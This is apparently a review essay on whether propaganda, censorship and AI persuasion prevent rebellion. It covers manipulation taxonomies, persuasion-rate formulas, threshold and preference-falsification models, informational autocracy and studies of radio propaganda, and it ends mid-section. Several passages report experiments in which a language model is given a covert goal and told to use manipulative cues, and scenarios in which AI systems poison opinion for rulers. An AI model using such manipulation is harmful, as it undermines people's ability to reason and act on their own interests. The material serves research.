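# Propaganda, cult tactics and AI persuasion as obstacles to rebellion

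## What persuasion, manipulation and acting against one's interests mean, and how effects are measured

Governments, political movements and religious groups use organised communication to win support and discourage resistance, and some keep the obedience of people who would be better off without them. Can communication alone keep people from trying to remove those in power, even when they would gain by doing so? Economists and political scientists have looked for an answer by studying the effects of state broadcasts and schoolbooks. Psychologists and sociologists have studied high-control groups, often called cults, which regulate their members' contacts, information and daily life. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems can change the beliefs and actions of the people who talk to them.

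The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found nothing more surprising than the ease with which the few govern the many. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion alone. Hume thought even a tyrant who rules by fear needs followers who obey him for some other reason, because one man can physically overpower only a few others. For example, a Roman emperor who ruled his subjects by force still had to lead his own guard by what they believed.

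Hume added that a ruler's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others", meaning that a subject obeys because he supposes everyone else supports the ruler. The same idea appears in later theories of preference falsification (publicly stating a political preference that differs from one's private one) and protest thresholds (how many others must already be protesting before a given person joins).

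None of this shows that the opinion is false or that rulers planted it. One opinion Hume had in mind is that the present government is as good as any other that people could easily set up, and sometimes that is correct. The question of whether persuasion stops people from rebelling when rebellion would benefit them is narrower than Hume's and needs more careful terms.

### Persuasion, manipulation and force

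*Rebellion* is open collective defiance of those in power, from mass protest and strikes to armed revolt. A regiment that refuses to fire on a crowd is rebelling, but a single deserter or someone who curses the president in private is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revolution groups rebellion with resistance, secession and revolution as rejections of a government's authority outside the constitution. The definition here is a little wider because it includes mass protest, which many constitutions permit.

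*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communication, without force. *Propaganda* is organised mass persuasion on behalf of a political power or cause, such as a wartime recruiting poster. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* includes a harsher definition, by Henderson in 1943, in which the propagandist gets the response he wants before his target "can deliberate freely". By that definition, propaganda always prevents free deliberation, whereas the neutral definition leaves this to be tested. For example, if a government drops leaflets with accurate casualty figures on enemy troops to make them surrender, the leaflets are propaganda in the neutral sense, but they may or may not leave the troops free to think.

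*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a taxonomy written mostly at Google DeepMind, is the most useful source for the finer distinctions. An overlapping team restated the taxonomy in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) because they needed definitions they could test on people.

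Suppose a fitness coach wants a client to train more often. If the coach lays out the evidence on exercise and heart disease and lets the client assess it, that is *rational persuasion*, which uses relevant facts and reasons that the target is free to examine. If the coach shames the client about his body, that is *manipulation*, which bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. (El-Sayed and colleagues use both of these examples.) If the coach claims that a blood test shows early diabetes, knowing that it doesn't, that is *deception*, the form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. An employer who docks the pay of staff who skip the company gym is using *coercion*, which removes or punishes options and may not change what the staff think of the gym.

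The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes him as writing that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Akbulut and colleagues also set aside nudging, which changes how a choice is laid out, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

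These categories overlap in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. The coach may cite real studies while sneering at the client. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Many definitions require it to be hidden or a kind of trickery, which fits lying but fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because the target can see what is going on. Other philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and a few doubt that any single definition will cover both trickery and pressure. A threat to withdraw friendship is hard to classify. It punishes an option, which makes it mild coercion by Raz's distinction, yet most people would call it emotional blackmail and count it as manipulation. This matters for the study of cults because a group that shuns anyone who leaves is making that threat on a large scale.

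States raise a similar problem. A broadcast announcing that soldiers will shoot protesters is communication, and it may well keep people indoors, but through fear of being shot. Economists who measure persuasion try to exclude such cases. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, leaves out both payment and outright coercion. This exclusion is hard to apply in a dictatorship. It would help to know whether the broadcast would still keep people indoors if they knew there were no soldiers to carry out the threat, but no regime will test this.

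AI systems add a difficulty about intent. A language model is a program that developers train first to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and then, usually using human ratings, to give answers that people find useful. A chatbot is a language model that users can converse with. Its operator can direct it with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

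Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, and it is unclear whether a program of this kind can do anything deliberately. Burtell and Woodside (2023) avoid the question in *Artificial Influence* by counting any process through which AI systems alter their users' beliefs as AI persuasion, because a system may shift beliefs that its designers never meant to affect. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise define manipulative output by the text's likely effect on the reader. Often, though, a person's intention is written into the system prompt. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal in every conversation. They instructed it in one version to use particular manipulative cues and in another not to invent misinformation or deceive, and a government could give a model either set of instructions.

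### What counts as against a person's interests

Manipulation can wrong a person even when nothing bad follows from it. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate *process harm*, the damage that manipulation does to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does, but that either can lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion does so when, for example, a parent follows sound advice to cook a nutritious meal and serves it to a child with an allergy that nobody knew about.

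Manipulation can also serve the interests of the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, feels tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. The friend has done something at least a little wrong, but she is better off for it. Similarly, a government that manipulates people by exaggerating the strength of its army may save their lives if it deters an uprising that the real army would have crushed.

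Researchers therefore measure the two harms separately. For process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted how many of the model's responses contained at least one of eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, pressure to conform and false urgency. For outcome harm, they measured changes in what participants believed and did. More cues did not reliably lead to more change. They call the second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a participant may have changed her mind for a good reason given in the same conversation. Almost every measure of persuasion has this ambiguity, since researchers cannot tell from a shift in opinion which part of the message caused it.

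Four tests are in use for deciding when a change counts as a loss, and they range from weak to strong.

1. The person moves away from an earlier view. On its own this proves very little. Take a man who swallows leftover antibiotics whenever he has a cold. A pharmacist explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act only on bacteria, and the man, who would have rated the pills at 90 out of 100, now rates them at 10. The swing is enormous, it goes against what he had planned to do, and he gains by it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. That much is true of the pharmacist as well.

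2. The person comes to believe something false. Researchers can check claims against the record, so this test is fairly easy to run. It misses the harm that a persuader can do with true statements, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion for that reason. It also catches false beliefs that cost nothing. A citizen who wrongly thinks that the president writes his own speeches is none the poorer.

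3. The person loses money or another measured good. Akbulut and colleagues let participants give up part of a bonus payment, for instance as a donation to a campaign group. Money is easy to count, but a person who gives it away has not always lost. Someone who parts with $3 for a cause she believes in has got what she paid for, unless the belief itself was a mistake.

4. The person suffers harm that they would reject if informed. This is the full meaning of *against a person's interests*: the persuasion leaves them worse off by a standard that they would accept if they knew all the relevant facts. The trouble is that nobody can interview the fully informed version of a participant. Ethics committees also stand in the way. Akbulut and colleagues regard it as indefensible to inflict real harm in an experiment, and so they worked with small stakes. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits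 manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The law is concerned with a level of damage that experimenters may not produce, and evidence at that level has to come from case records and from people's accounts after the event.

Rebellion makes the fourth test harder still. Even if every citizen would be better off without the ruler, one citizen may not gain by joining a revolt, because she risks prison and adds very little to its chance of success. A broadcast that persuades her to stay home may therefore serve her interests, but if it persuades enough people, it may leave everyone worse off, including her. The answer also depends on what would have happened without the broadcast, since the revolt might have failed or brought in a worse ruler.

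### Measuring the size of an effect

The simplest measure is the *percentage-point (pp) effect*, the difference in outcome between a group that receives a message and a control group that does not. If 34% of the first group and 30% of the second sign a petition, the effect is 4 pp. Researchers also report attitude shifts in points, using a 0–100 scale of agreement. These figures are averages, so a 4-point shift may mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by 40. Both kinds of effect can appear as "4 pp" in a table, but a rise in the share of people who act is much closer to rebellion than a shift in agreement.

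An *odds ratio* divides one group's odds by another's, where the odds are the share who act divided by the share who do not. For the same petition, the odds are 0.52 (34/66) in one group and 0.43 (30/70) in the other, so the odds ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference. Odds ratios can make small changes in rare events look large. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of about 2, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives only 1.5.

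The meaning of a ratio depends on the comparison group. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control participants read a set of cards with arguments for the same side that the model argued for. A ratio of 1.0 therefore means the conversation worked no better than the cards, though both may have persuaded people.

Neither measure takes account of how many people the message reached, or of how many were already convinced. The *persuasion rate* does. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those whom the message reaches and who would not have acted anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

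$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

where

- $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who take the action;
- $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group who receive the message;
- $y_0$ is the share who would take the action if there were no message at all.

A message can convert only the share $1 - y_0$ who would not otherwise act. If it reaches a share $e$ of a group and converts a fraction $f$ of the unconvinced people it reaches, the share who act is $y = y_0 + e f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the standalone $y_0$, and solving for $f$ gives the formula. The factor of 100 turns the fraction into a percentage.

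In the petition example, if the message reached half of the treatment group and none of the control group, exposure differs by 0.50. The shares who act differ by 0.04 and $y_0$ is 0.30, so $f$ = 100 × (0.04/0.50) × (1/0.70), or about 11%. The raw effect is 4 points, but roughly one in nine of the people who received the message and would not otherwise have acted did so because of it.

In most field studies, researchers don't observe $y_0$, so they use the control group's share $y_C$ instead. This is safe when few people in the control group saw the message or when the effect is small. In the petition example, if 20% of the control group and 70% of the treatment group had seen the message, the corrected $y_0$ would be 28.4%, and $f$ would still be about 11%.

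DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey gives some idea of ordinary persuasion rates. In a 1998 election in New Haven, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. Canvassers reached only 27% of the households on their list, so the persuasion rate was about 16%. For mailed cards with the same content, the rate was 1%. Voting was easy and respectable, and few people felt strongly about the election, so these rates can't be applied directly to revolt.

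The formula for the rate assumes that exposure is random and that $f$ is constant, which is doubtful wherever people choose their own newspapers and channels. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines a strictly causal version, the probability that someone who would not act without the message acts when they receive it, and concludes that the usual formula often overstates this probability.

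Correcting for people already convinced can make a large difference when measuring effects on rebellion, because so few people rebel in the first place. Imagine a country where 5% would join a protest if there were no propaganda, and 4% join when everyone hears it. The regime wants people to stay at home, so $y_0$ is 95%, $y_T$ is 96%, and the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01/0.05, or 20%. The propaganda changed turnout by only 1 pp, but it kept one in five would-be protesters at home. An experiment with a thousand people in each group could not reliably distinguish a 1 pp effect from chance.

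## Theory: how persuasion could prevent a rebellion

Most people who dislike their government never rebel, even when they would be glad to see it fall. Much of this inaction has nothing to do with propaganda, so a theory of how persuasion prevents rebellion has to start with why unhappy people don't rebel even without it.

### Why discontent is not enough

Suppose a farmer would gain $10,000 from the fall of a dictator. If other people overthrow the dictator, he gets the money whether or not he marched with them. His marching might raise the chance of success by one in a million, which is worth one cent to him, but it could also get him imprisoned. So he stays home, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way.

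Economists call this the *free-rider problem*, and Tullock (1971) applied it to revolts in *The paradox of revolution*. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) restates the argument that a better government is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped bring it about. Only those who expect a personal reward, such as a post in the new government, have a good reason to take part. Tullock therefore expected coups by insiders and hardly any mass uprisings.

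Yet crowds do seem to have brought down governments, as Apolte concedes, so a dictator probably has to worry about public opinion as well as his generals. Crowds may succeed partly because some people value protest for its own sake, perhaps because they want to be part of a historic moment, though Tullock doubted that such motives mattered much. Another reason may be that protest gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone.

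*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) bases a theory of riots on this growing safety. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. In a square of 100 people, for example, one person might have a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone.
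2. One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins.
3. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins.
4. This goes on until the person with threshold 99 joins, and all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but everyone else sees only one rioter. Two people would join if a second rioter appeared, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person in it.

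The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. A large change in the average can also leave the number of rioters unchanged. If an opposition leaflet lowered every threshold between 50 and 99 by 40 in the crowd where only one person riots, the average would fall by 20 points, but still only one person would riot, because nobody would have a threshold of 1.

In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r(t)$ be the share rioting at time $t$. Everyone whose threshold the crowd has reached joins in the next period, so

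$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, about six people out of 100 rioted. When it was just over 12.2, nearly all of them did, although the average was the same.

This makes the effect of propaganda hard to measure, because the outcome in these examples depends on whose opinion moved, which an average conceals. It is also hard to infer anything from the absence of a protest. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of those crowds contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% contain one such person and nobody willing to follow. Half the crowds therefore stay peaceful by chance, and a government that had just run a propaganda campaign might well wrongly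 credit the campaign.

The simple model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives them equal weight. Granovetter relaxed this by letting people count their friends twice. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a man with a threshold of 50% knows 20 of the 100, of whom 15 are rioting. He perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. If his friends had stayed at home, he would not have joined. A government or a sect can therefore change what a person does by changing who his friends are, without changing any of his opinions.

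### When people hide what they think

Granovetter took thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain where they come from and why outsiders can't see them. In his model, each person privately prefers either the government or the opposition, and chooses which to support in public. The rewards for supporting a side grow with the number of its other supporters. Supporting the side one privately dislikes causes psychological discomfort, because it means hiding one's real preference. Each person ignores his effect on the outcome, as Tullock's farmer does, and weighs the rewards against this discomfort.

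People who hate the government may therefore praise it as long as they believe that most others support it. This is called preference falsification, and it can sustain itself because each person's praise helps mislead the others. Hardship alone may not be enough to cause a revolt, and Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal on this point: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." In one of his examples, a fifth of the population privately wants everything the opposition offers, but none of them admits it.

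Apolte combines thresholds with the free-rider problem in a formula that one can work through by hand. For people who value protest for its own sake, a person speaks out if

$$G > (1-s^*)\,\bar{\pi}\,C\,r$$

where

- $G$ is the satisfaction of speaking out;
- $s^*$ is the share of people whom everyone expects to be disloyal;
- $\bar{\pi}$ is the chance that the government survives if nobody turns against it;
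- $C$ is the punishment, which it can inflict only if it survives;
- $r$ is the person's sensitivity to risk, spread evenly from 1 to 2.

The share who actually speak out is then $s = G/[(1-s^*)\bar{\pi}C] - 1$, bounded between 0 and 1. Suppose $G$ is three quarters of $\bar{\pi}C$. If people expect 60% to be disloyal, 87.5% speak out, expectations rise to match, and soon everyone speaks out. If people expect 40%, only 25% speak out, and expectations fall until nobody does. The grievances and the punishment are the same in both cases. Apolte includes a term for outside manipulation of $s^*$, through which propaganda can enter the model. In this example, propaganda would only have to move the expected share from just above 50% to just below.

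Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions come as a surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately doubted that the Shah would go. Hidden discontent would explain the surprise, but so would new discontent. Iranians who turned against the Shah during 1978 would have surprised the CIA just as much, and might later have remembered hating him all along. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what people privately thought before the revolt.

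### Three ways for communication to block a revolt

In these models, a ruler can use words to change three things: what people want, what they expect of one another, and what they know about one another's knowledge.

*Contentment* means that people come to prefer the government, or at least to dislike it less. It gives the government the most security because, as Kuran shows, if too few people privately want change, no jump in the apparent size of the opposition can start a revolution. Contentment is probably also the hardest to achieve with words alone, since people can compare what they hear with what they experience, such as the price of bread.

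*Discouragement* leaves people unhappy but convinces them that the regime is strong or that their neighbours are loyal. The propaganda need not be believable, because putting it everywhere demonstrates power. The political scientist Haifeng Huang explains crude propaganda in China this way. Discouragement can also be honest. If the army really would crush a revolt, a government that proves this to its citizens has used rational persuasion, though backed by a threat. But discouragement can fail very quickly. In another of Kuran's examples, everyone supports the government in public, but that support would fall to nothing if people came to believe that more than 20% were against it. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments indoctrinate even their former comrades because they remember how fast the last regime collapsed.

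*Isolation* means preventing common knowledge of discontent. Suppose that 80 of the 100 workers in a factory want to strike, but each will do so only if she expects at least 60 others to join her. If every worker gets a private letter with the true figure but thinks she alone received it, she expects the others to keep working, so she does too. If someone reads the same letter aloud in the canteen, each worker knows that the others have heard it, and a strike becomes possible. A censor who bans the reading but allows the letters can therefore prevent a strike without changing anyone's opinion of the employer or planting a false belief. This kind of censorship may not count as persuasion, since it works by stopping communication.

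### Rulers who seem competent

The most developed theory of how contentment could prevent rebellion comes from the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), they argue that many recent dictators survive by convincing the public that they govern well. Examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Vladimir Putin in Russia. Unlike Hitler and Stalin, who tried to give their subjects new values, these rulers mostly accept the values people already have and claim to be delivering what people want.

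In the formal model in *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), citizens can't observe directly whether the ruler is competent. They infer it from their living standards, from state propaganda and from what a better-informed elite tells them through independent media. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, on censorship, on buying off the elite or on police. An earlier version, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, implies that an incompetent ruler can stay in power if economic shocks are not too large, and that his reputation may even grow while living standards fall.

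Propaganda of this sort can mislead even citizens who reason correctly. Suppose half of all rulers are competent. Competent rulers have good economic news on television 90% of the time, and incompetent ones manage 60% by suppressing bad news. A citizen who knows all this and sees good news should raise her estimate that the ruler is competent from 50% to 60%. If the ruler is incompetent, she has moved further from the truth. But if incompetent rulers also managed 90%, her estimate would stay at 50%. The propaganda therefore works only if people think that incompetent rulers can't always produce good news.

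Guriev and Treisman support the theory with data on rulers of non-democracies who lasted at least five years. Of those who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. These figures show that newer dictators kill less, but they would look the same if the public were content for some other reason, such as economic growth. Guriev and Treisman also mention the spread of education, human rights monitoring and the declining appeal of authoritarian ideologies as possible reasons for the decline in killings. The evidence that rulers believe in persuasion is stronger. For example, Fujimori's intelligence chief paid television stations millions of dollars in bribes for favourable coverage.

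Rulers also combine persuasion with coercion. Lee Kuan Yew recalled ending a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and then telling the parents that dysentery would spread. The warning may have been true, but only because he had cut off the water. The students went home without violence.

A larger problem is that citizens in the 2020 model overthrow a ruler as soon as they conclude that he is incompetent. Tullock and Kuran would both object that acting on this conclusion is harder than reaching it. If they are right, the theory overstates how much a ruler needs to be popular, since many unpopular rulers would survive because citizens are afraid to rebel or leave it to others.

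The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass propaganda usually fails to change minds, because people are wary of messages that serve the speaker's interests or would leave them worse off if they accepted them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex describes his unpublished research on China's *People's Daily*. His impression is that readers know the newspaper favours the government, allow for the bias and still learn something from it. Guriev and Treisman's survey data suggest that this wariness varies within a country. In authoritarian states, highly educated people are more critical of the government and more aware of censorship than others are, while in democracies they tend to approve of the government more than others do.

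Even if Mercier is right, his objection applies mainly to the idea that persuasion prevents rebellion by making people content. Someone who laughs at the evening news may still notice that every channel carries it and that nobody laughs at it in public.

### Arguments that AI could make dictatorship last

Two early essays put persuasion at the centre of the danger from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), asked whether humanity could lose control of its future through such tools even if no AI system had general intelligence or goals of its own. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021), treated persuasive AI as a danger somewhat separate from AI systems that seek power themselves. To reach a lasting dictatorship from this starting point, one needs roughly four premises:

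- AI systems become much more persuasive than human propagandists, which experimenters have begun to test.
- A ruler controls the systems that most people use.
- People don't learn to discount what these systems tell them.
- The resulting opinions last, and they keep people from acting.

None of these premises requires cameras or weapons. Theories of revolt cast the most doubt on the last one, because people can favor a rebellion without joining it, or join one they don't favor.

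By contrast, the case that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, makes for the possibility of "stable totalitarianism" depends very little on AI persuasion. It has three steps. Totalitarian regimes continue to arise. One of them comes to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government. It then removes the forces that have ended such regimes before. AI-supported weapons deal with foreign rivals, surveillance helps to find and crush resistance at home, and an AI system pursues the dictator's goals after he dies. 80,000 Hours puts the probability of this happening at below 1% over roughly the next century, and calls its own calculation highly simplified. The economist Bryan Caplan has put the chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5%. Both figures are educated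 guesses.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also bases his argument on force. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Truex quotes, he argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI systems would have no such limits. This answers Hume's point about tyrants and their guards. If machines replaced the guards, the tyrant would have no guards to persuade, and there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Persuasion would then matter less to a ruler's survival. A ruler would still depend on whoever supplies the machines, though. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist whom Truex interviewed, points out that governments relying on Chinese or American models could lose access whenever the supplier chose.

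Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites have always needed workers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI and robots do the work, elites lose a reason to pay for schools or tolerate democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Here too, nobody would have to change anyone's mind, because a general strike would no longer be a threat.

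Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, combines most of these premises. In an interview with Qureshi, she describes how power could become concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue, but biased AI systems help parties select the candidates. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Some of this is persuasion, since Hadshar expects powerful organisations to poison public opinion against their opponents and hide what they are doing. But the handouts are payment, and the loss of jobs removes people's leverage. People might also fail to resist because events move too fast or a war distracts them, neither of which requires deception.

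Hadshar's account of what people fail to notice is the part of the scenario that most resembles isolation. If citizens need AI systems to keep up with events, whoever controls those systems influences what people know and what they think others know. The scenario also raises a question about voters' interests, because those who take the handouts may be better off than before. Whether they have lost anything depends on how much they would mind, if fully informed, that their votes no longer decide much.

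### Rival persuaders, scarce attention and help for dissidents

Pan doubts that AI persuasion will work as well in public life as it does in experiments. In a real election, every party will use the same tools to compete for voters, who can pay attention to only a few messages even if propaganda becomes almost free to produce.

Both points are stronger in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that a few AI models now have a position like that of the few television channels before cable. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the models that remain, so most people will use a domestic one such as DeepSeek. Pan agrees that whoever controls such models could have a lot of influence. Limited attention can also help a censor. Roberts has studied *flooding*, in which a government puts out large amounts of distracting material,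 especially in a crisis. This can work even if nobody believes the material, as long as it makes people miss the announcement of a protest.

Truex suggested that a government might learn enough about each citizen to send him the right message when he is thinking of protesting. Roberts replied that studies of targeted messages have not found large effects, but that targeting might still matter for a few important people. Granovetter's crowd shows why this exception could be serious. A government that found the one person with threshold 1 and persuaded him to raise it to 2 would have stopped the riot, yet an experiment on the whole crowd would have found an average effect of almost nothing. But the government would have to know everyone's threshold, and people have good reasons to hide theirs.

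Surveillance could supply some of that knowledge. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues distinguish between collecting information about citizens and controlling the information that reaches them. A Chinese police platform in Xinjiang collects information, combining camera footage, WiFi data and checkpoint records to flag people as risky. Such systems raise people's thresholds for joining a protest by making it more dangerous, without persuading anyone.

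These systems can also backfire. Truex imagines a population in which one person in 100 is a real dissident and the system wrongly flags another five to ten. Each mistake gives a loyal citizen a reason to become disloyal. Roberts notes that more accurate systems might provoke less resistance. She also describes an argument by Eddie Yang of Purdue University that self-censorship leaves developers with few examples of sensitive speech for training an AI censor. The censor may then fail in a crisis, when people suddenly start to say what they think.

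AI can also help the opposition. Roberts suggests that activists could use it to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, a task that once required an organisation, which the police could shut down. Barez and colleagues want researchers to build tools for citizens, such as software that scrambles faces in real time, although they expect an arms race and bans. Pan notes that Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models. Anyone can then run these models privately and retrain them to remove some of the political restrictions. She finds it hard to see how people in China could use the models independently if the companies kept them closed and obeyed the government.

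## Natural experiments with broadcasts and schoolbooks

Theory can describe how propaganda might prevent a revolt, but not how many people it persuades. Comparing people who hear a broadcast with people who don't is an unreliable way to measure this, because people choose what they listen to. If viewers of a state channel like the government more than other people do, the channel may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already agreed with it.

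In a *natural experiment*, something other than people's own choice determines who gets the message. Suppose a ridge separates two villages, and only the northern one can pick up the state radio station. The ridge's location has nothing to do with politics, so if the villages are otherwise alike, a later difference in how they vote is probably due to the radio. A school reform can also serve as a natural experiment if some provinces get the new textbooks a year before others.

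The comparison is fair only if the villages were similar before the broadcasts began, people didn't move north for the radio, and the ridge doesn't affect votes in some other way, such as by cutting the southern village off from a market town. The message must also stay mostly within the signal's range. If northerners repeat the news to their southern cousins, both villages have heard it and the difference between them shrinks. Census data and old election results help check most of these conditions, but gossip is hard to trace. That is a serious problem for studies of protest, since in Granovetter's model people act on what they see others do.

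### Hate radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas of Germany with and without access to radio. While the democratic Weimar government controlled the news and used it to support itself, the Nazis gained popularity more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations began to broadcast for him. In the campaign for the last competitive election, that March, the Nazis gained more support in areas with radio.

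The reversal is the most convincing part. If areas with radio had disliked the Nazis only because those areas were richer or more urban, they should have kept disliking them in 1933. But radio was not the only thing that changed that winter. Nazi stormtroopers were also beating and arresting opponents, which would distort the comparison if they did more of it in areas with radio.

Adena and colleagues found that once the dictatorship was in place, radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews. The broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and reduced support for the Nazi message in places where anti-Semitism had been weak.

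The best-known study of propaganda and violence, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014), examines RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Rwanda is very hilly, so some villages could receive the station while their neighbours could not. Yanagizawa-Drott combined a map of reception with village-level data on the violence. An earlier draft describes these data as records of prosecutions. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the broadcasts.

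RTLM also increased militia violence in villages near those with reception, which fits Granovetter's model. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that these spillovers caused more militia violence than direct exposure did, so a study of only the villages with reception would miss most of the station's effect on the militias.

In 2007, the political scientist Scott Straus had concluded, contrary to the popular view, that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent. He had studied the reach, timing and content of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators. His conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the estimate of 10%, which leaves 90% of the violence to other causes. A more difficult objection to the estimate is that people who could receive the station didn't necessarily listen to it. A village with a perfect signal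 may have had few working radios, and a man from a village with no signal may have listened in a bar elsewhere. Unless researchers know how people used their radios, they can't be sure that a map of reception measures exposure.

Neither study provides direct evidence about rebellion. The Rwandans whom RTLM mobilised were killing on behalf of those in power, not defying them. But a government facing a revolt also needs people who will inform on their neighbours or attack them, and the two cases suggest that broadcasts can help mobilise such people.

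### People who already agree

Russian television in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence on who is persuaded by propaganda and who resists it. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) asked whether an obviously slanted channel can still influence elections. Whether Ukrainians could receive the Russian analogue signal had little to do with their politics. Using very local election results and their own survey, they estimated that Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties in the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. It seems to have changed how people voted rather than who turned out.

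The effect was largest among voters who were already strongly pro-Russian. Others reacted against the broadcasts and became less likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. *When does Russian propaganda work*, by Peisakhin and Rozenas, adds that the broadcasts pushed the two sides further apart.

An average can therefore be misleading. In a town where 60% of people sympathise with a broadcaster and 40% dislike it, its broadcasts might raise support by 5 points in the first group and lower it by 5 points in the second. Average support would then rise by 1 point. In a town with the proportions reversed, the same broadcasts would lower average support by 1 point. Someone who studied only one of these towns would conclude that the propaganda had a small effect, and might get its direction wrong for the rest of the country.

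This pattern is a problem for a government that wants to talk its opponents out of rebelling. The people most likely to rebel already dislike the government, so its broadcasts are most likely to annoy them. It can still gain by making its supporters more zealous or by keeping lukewarm supporters from drifting away. The backlash may also depend on people having alternatives. Ukrainians who were disgusted by Russian television could watch other channels and vote for other parties, options that people in a dictatorship often lack.

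### Schoolbooks

Children have fewer settled opinions than adults, and they can't avoid a lesson as easily as a viewer can avoid a broadcast. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues studied a new high-school curriculum that the Chinese government introduced province by province. They read government documents to learn what officials wanted students to believe, and checked that the textbooks had changed to match. One aim, according to VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, was for students to appreciate the virtues of state-owned enterprises. Another was for them to study the "Three Represents", a doctrine of the former leader Jiang Zemin that includes extending power to new parts of society.

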